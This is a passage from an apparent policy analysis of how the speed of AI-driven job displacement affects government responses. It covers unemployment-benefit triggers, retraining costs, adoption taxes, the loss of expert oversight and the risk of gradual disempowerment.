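|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Enlarging an existing benefit | 12% | 10% |
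| 18 months | Most of the SAFE AI Act, once passed | 29% | 12% |
| 3 years | A new program that Congress debates for a year or two | 61% | 15% |
| 5 years | The first graduates of that program | 90% | 19% |
| 9 years | Unemployment insurance in the Depression | nearly all | 29% |

In a 30-year transition, even the slowest of these responses arrives in time for most of the people who need it. Schools can change what they teach, and students who start a four-year degree when the transition begins graduate when 17% of the displacement has happened. Employers can reduce jobs by not replacing people who retire. The government has time to evaluate a training program and try another if it fails.

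In a 5-year transition, students who enroll at the start graduate when 79% of the displacement has happened. A new retraining program would mostly serve people who had already been out of work for years. The government would have to rely on what it could expand within months, mainly unemployment benefits and existing colleges, and perhaps on hiring people directly, as Roosevelt did. Robusto points out that unemployment insurance can use existing offices and systems but is designed for short-term job loss. Retraining becomes less effective if AI improves very quickly or affects many industries at once.

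Congress can shorten the lag by deciding in advance. In 1944 it passed the GI Bill, which gave veterans college places, housing and unemployment benefits, before most of them had come home. Robusto reports that it helped nearly 8 million people and that the country almost entirely avoided a rise in unemployment after the war. But Congress knew roughly when the soldiers would return and how many there were, and it doesn't know when AI will displace workers or how many.

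### Automatic triggers

A trigger starts or enlarges a program when a statistic crosses a set level, so Congress doesn't need to vote during the emergency. NELP's *The Unemployment Insurance Modernization and Recession Readiness Act Will Help Workers* supports automatic extensions, arguing that past Congresses had to improvise emergency programs because the ordinary system was too weak.

Senator Bennet (2025) summarizes the triggers in that bill, an earlier version of the Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act. Unemployed people would get 13 more weeks of benefits in any of three cases. One uses the number of people claiming benefits. The other two use a three-month average of the unemployment rate:

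- **Level:** the state or national rate is 5.5% or more.
- **Rise:** the national rate is at least 0.5 points above its lowest three-month average in the past year.

The 2026 version of the bill could extend unemployment benefits to 52 weeks when unemployment reaches 8.5%, according to *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears* (Blake, 2026).

A rough calculation for a transition of size 20% adds the displaced workers to an ordinary unemployment rate of 4% and assumes they are out of work for an average of either one year or four and a half years.

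| Trigger | 5-year transition | 30-year transition |
|---|---|---|
| Rise of 0.5 points | Around the start | Never |
| Level of 5.5% | Within the first year | Never, or after 5 to 6 years if people are out of work for long |
| Level of 8.5% | Never, or after 18 months if people are out of work for long | Never |

The rise trigger works well for distinguishing a fast transition from a slow one, but the 8.5% trigger is much less useful. If displaced workers take a year to find new jobs, unemployment peaks at just under 8% even in the 5-year transition, so nobody gets the extra weeks.

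Any trigger based on unemployment misses people who have stopped looking for work. A trigger could instead use the share of people aged 25 to 54 who have jobs, which falls whether people without jobs are looking for work or have given up. Graduates who never get a first job usually can't claim unemployment benefits. The Senate bill's jobseeker's allowance, meant for people ordinary unemployment insurance doesn't cover, might help.

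### What economists would support

Karger and colleagues asked their panel to judge six policies. The table gives the median economist's estimate of how five of them would affect labor force participation in 2030, and the share of economists and of the public who would adopt each one.

| Policy | Effect on participation | Economists in favor | Public in favor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining: up to $25,000 a year for two years | +0.5 to +1 point | 71.8% | 78.5% |
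| Unemployment benefits of 75% of pay for up to 18 months | none | 62.3% | 64.0% |
| Universal basic income of $1,000 a month | −2 points | 37.4% | 47.9% |
| Tax on heavy users of electricity for AI | none | 30.5% | 55.2% |
| Guaranteed job at $15 an hour or more | +1 to +2 points | 13.7% | 57.1% |

The sixth policy, a large public investment in AI research and infrastructure, would add 0.2 to 0.3 points to annual growth but nothing to participation.

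Economists favor retraining but expect it to achieve little. With rapid AI progress, they think it would raise labor force participation by 1 percentage point, which Karger and colleagues put at 2.76 million people, and add 0.2 points to growth. Several doubted that retraining could keep up if AI improved faster than people could learn. The economists also gave retraining only a 10% chance of becoming law by the end of 2026, and gave basic income or a job guarantee less than 1%. Some argued that Congress wouldn't act until AI had caused more disruption, which would be too late in a short transition.

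The survey question about policy support didn't specify a scenario, so the answers don't show which policies economists would choose for a 5-year transition. A shorter transition makes the peak cost of retraining much higher. If everyone displaced in the peak year of a 5-year transition of size 20% took a two-year place at $25,000 a year, that year's intake would cost about $375 billion. For a 30-year transition of the same size, the peak year's intake would cost about $60 billion. Not everyone would enroll, but the ratio between the two costs would be similar.

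### Slowing adoption

If governments can't act faster, they could try to slow the transition down. Three economic models support this, each for a different reason.

In *Should Robots Be Taxed?* (2022), Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles consider a government that can see how much people earn but not what kind of work they do, so it can't directly compensate the workers whom robots replace. A tax on robots helps those workers indirectly by supporting their wages. The tax is worthwhile only until the people who chose their occupation before the robots arrived have retired, after which the best rate is zero.

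In Beraja and Zorzi's *Inefficient Automation*, firms automate too quickly, even judged on efficiency alone, because displaced workers can't easily borrow. Automation costs these workers wages now, while many of the gains come later, and someone who has to pay rent this month values income now much more than a firm does. The best policy slows automation only while workers are moving to new jobs.

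*Optimal Gradualism* (Lehr and Restrepo, 2022) proposes temporary taxes on new technology or trade that decline as workers adjust. A small tax sacrifices little of the savings from new technology because it stops only the least valuable uses. If the yearly savings from replacing a worker with AI ranged evenly from zero to $50,000 across jobs, a yearly tax of $5,000 per replacement would stop a tenth of replacements but lose only 1% of the total savings. A $25,000 tax would stop half of them and lose a quarter of the savings.

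The main objection to delay is that it postpones the benefits too, and a tax strong enough to change the length much wouldn't be small. Suppose the finished transition would raise American output by 10%, or about $3 trillion a year. Stretching it from 5 years to 12, close to the length favored in Levy Yeyati's model, with the same start would delay the midpoint by 3.5 years. The country would lose about 3.5 years of the full gain, or $10.5 trillion, which is about $310,000 for each of the 34 million people displaced. If a government could find those people and pay them, it could let the transition go ahead and make them far better off than a delay would.

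The calculation leaves out the output lost while people are unemployed, which a slower transition would reduce. It also assumes that governments would share the gains, but the aid they gave factory workers displaced by Chinese imports didn't make up those workers' losses. A slowdown protects workers even if Congress never agrees to compensate them.

A tax on adoption also has to pass Congress, so it doesn't avoid the policy lag. Casar's bill partly addresses this by automatically raising the tax rate when unemployment rises. But it taxes AI companies on the higher of the value of the AI output they sell or their revenue from AI products, so an AI tool that helps a nurse would be taxed the same as one that replaces a clerk. Ending such a tax suddenly could also release an overhang, and phasing it out gradually would reduce that risk.

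### Time for regulators to learn

Regulators need time to find out what AI systems do once people rely on them. Some errors can show up quickly. A widely used system could handle 30,000 cases in a day, and if it made no serious errors, a regulator could be about 95% confident that its rate of serious errors is below 1 in 10,000. Other mistakes take years to appear, however many cases the system handles. Regulators can't tell whether an AI system approves the wrong mortgages until borrowers have had time to default.

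Even simple automation can do harm for years before anyone stops it. From 2016, the Australian government used an automated system, later known as Robodebt, to find welfare recipients it thought it had overpaid. The system spread a person's yearly income evenly over the year, which produced false debts for people with irregular work, and staff no longer checked most cases. The government did not concede in court that the method was unlawful until November 2019. In a 5-year transition, displacement rises from 10% to 61% of its eventual total in three years, so by the time a similar mistake came to light, employers might have let go most of the people who could do the work instead.

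Putting rules in place also takes time. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and the Act's main rules for high-risk uses, including hiring, were originally due to apply in August 2026. That timetable was already longer than a 5-year transition, and in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the rules.

According to Hashim and colleagues, the SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let a federal agency require limits on how fast AI's capabilities grow. Such limits would lengthen the transition only if firms are waiting for better models.

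### Who checks the AI's work

Firms need experienced people who can tell when AI is wrong. Those people learned by doing junior work, which AI seems to be taking first.

A hiring freeze can take decades to cause a shortage of experts. If careers last 40 years, workers are spread evenly by age, and becoming an expert takes 10 years, then three-quarters of workers are experts. After hiring stops, the number of experts stays the same for 10 years, because existing juniors replace those who retire. It then falls each year by 2.5% of the original workforce. If firms need only a quarter of the original workforce to check AI's work, they start to run short of experts 30 years after the freeze begins.

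Fast replacement shortens that time because firms also dismiss experts. A firm that cuts three-quarters of its staff in five years and keeps only experts has just enough checkers at first, but no juniors to replace those who retire. Hiring and training replacements would take 10 years. In a 30-year transition, firms could keep hiring a few juniors each year and learn how many checkers they need.

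People may also lose the skill while they keep the job. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors in Poland who look for precancerous growths during colonoscopies. After their clinics began using AI to help find the growths, the doctors' detection rate in procedures without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study wasn't a randomized trial, so something else may have changed at the same time. But the drop fits the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's argument in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automation leaves people to step in when it fails, while taking away the practice they need to do it.

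AI may become reliable enough that nobody has to check it, or other AI systems may do the checking. A firm that relied on either possibility and turned out to be wrong would have nobody left who could do the work. Keeping a few people in practice, as airlines do by having pilots fly by hand in simulators, would cost little and guard against this.

### Do institutions need workers?

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue that a labor transition could weaken people's control over their institutions, even if every AI system did what its owners wanted. Governments and companies respond to people partly because of votes and laws, and partly because they need people's work. Workers pay taxes, staff armies and offices, and can go on strike. If AI did most of the work, governments could raise their revenue from AI companies and would have less to lose by ignoring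 everyone else. Economic power also shapes politics and culture, so people's loss of influence in one area could speed up its loss in the others.

Retired people are a counterexample. Most don't work, yet Social Security and Medicare, which mainly serve them, are among the largest programs in the federal budget. Voting seems to protect people even when their labor isn't needed. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that retired people live in a society that still depends on workers, who expect to retire too. There has not yet been a democracy in which most adults are economically unnecessary.

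Countries that live on oil revenue are the nearest comparison to countries after an AI labor transition, because their governments depend less on taxing workers. Michael Ross found in 2001 that oil wealth tends to hinder democracy. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo, who followed countries over a much longer period, found in 2011 that it generally doesn't. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has stayed one, which suggests that institutions built beforehand can last.

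How much influence people lose depends more on how many workers AI displaces than on how long the transition takes. If AI displaces 20% of workers, governments still need the other 80%. But a longer transition gives people more time to secure other sources of influence, such as a share in the ownership of AI companies, while they can still bargain with their labor. West Coast dockworkers, for example, won their guarantees in 1960, when containers still carried little cargo.

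Congress acted within two weeks in 2020 because the job losses were sudden and obvious. The danger of a slow, 30-year transition is that no single year might be alarming enough to make anyone act, just as the rise trigger never goes off.

### Acting before the length is known

A government that prepares for a short transition may waste money if the transition turns out to be long. If it waits, it may respond too late. Let p be the probability of a short transition, F the cost of a false alarm and L the cost of a late response. Preparing is worthwhile if

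p × L > (1 − p) × F

The illustrative forecast for office work gave a 7% chance of a transition lasting under 5 years and a 30% chance of one lasting under 10 years. Preparing for a transition of under 5 years is worthwhile only if a late response would do more than 13 times as much harm as a false alarm. For a transition of under 10 years, a late response would need to do just over twice as much harm.

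The rise trigger passes this test easily. The same rule gave a false alarm in the summer of 2024, when unemployment rose by half a point and no recession followed. If it had given a million people 13 extra weeks of benefits at $450 a week, it would have cost about $6 billion, paid to people who were out of work. If a 5-year transition has a 7% probability, the trigger is worthwhile if it would save about $2,300 for each of the 34 million people displaced in that transition.

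Paying in advance for retraining places is much harder to justify. A government that bought 7.5 million two-year places when only 1.2 million people needed them would waste about $315 billion. If there were a 7% chance of needing them all, buying early would be worthwhile only if a late response cost more than $4 trillion, or over $120,000 for each displaced worker. It makes more sense to plan the courses, agree on who would teach them and pass the funding rules, then pay for places as people need them.

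Governments have made both mistakes. In 1962 Congress passed the Manpower Development and Training Act, largely to retrain workers displaced by automation. Unemployment then fell, and the government turned the program toward young and disadvantaged workers, so it was still useful even though the alarm about automation proved false. The late response to Chinese imports did much more lasting damage.

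These arguments favor measures that help workers regardless of why they lost their jobs. The Economic Policy Institute's *A pro-worker AI policy playbook* recommends strengthening support for anyone who loses a job, for any reason. Equitable Growth's *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation* (2026) argues that uncertainty about the pace of the transition doesn't excuse failing to pass measures that would help workers now. Support that doesn't depend on the cause also avoids disputes over whether AI caused a particular layoff, which could delay payments when speed matters most.

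Unemployment benefits would not be enough in a large, fast transition. Monroe (2026) argues in *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era* that sweeping job losses would require other responses too. Benefits give people time to find another job, but in a 5-year transition the economy might need much longer than 52 weeks to create enough jobs. Congress could decide now what happens when benefits run out. For example, it could create a public jobs program that starts automatically if the employment rate among people aged 25 to 54 falls by several percentage points. The program would cost little unless it was triggered, and agencies could prepare for it in the meantime.
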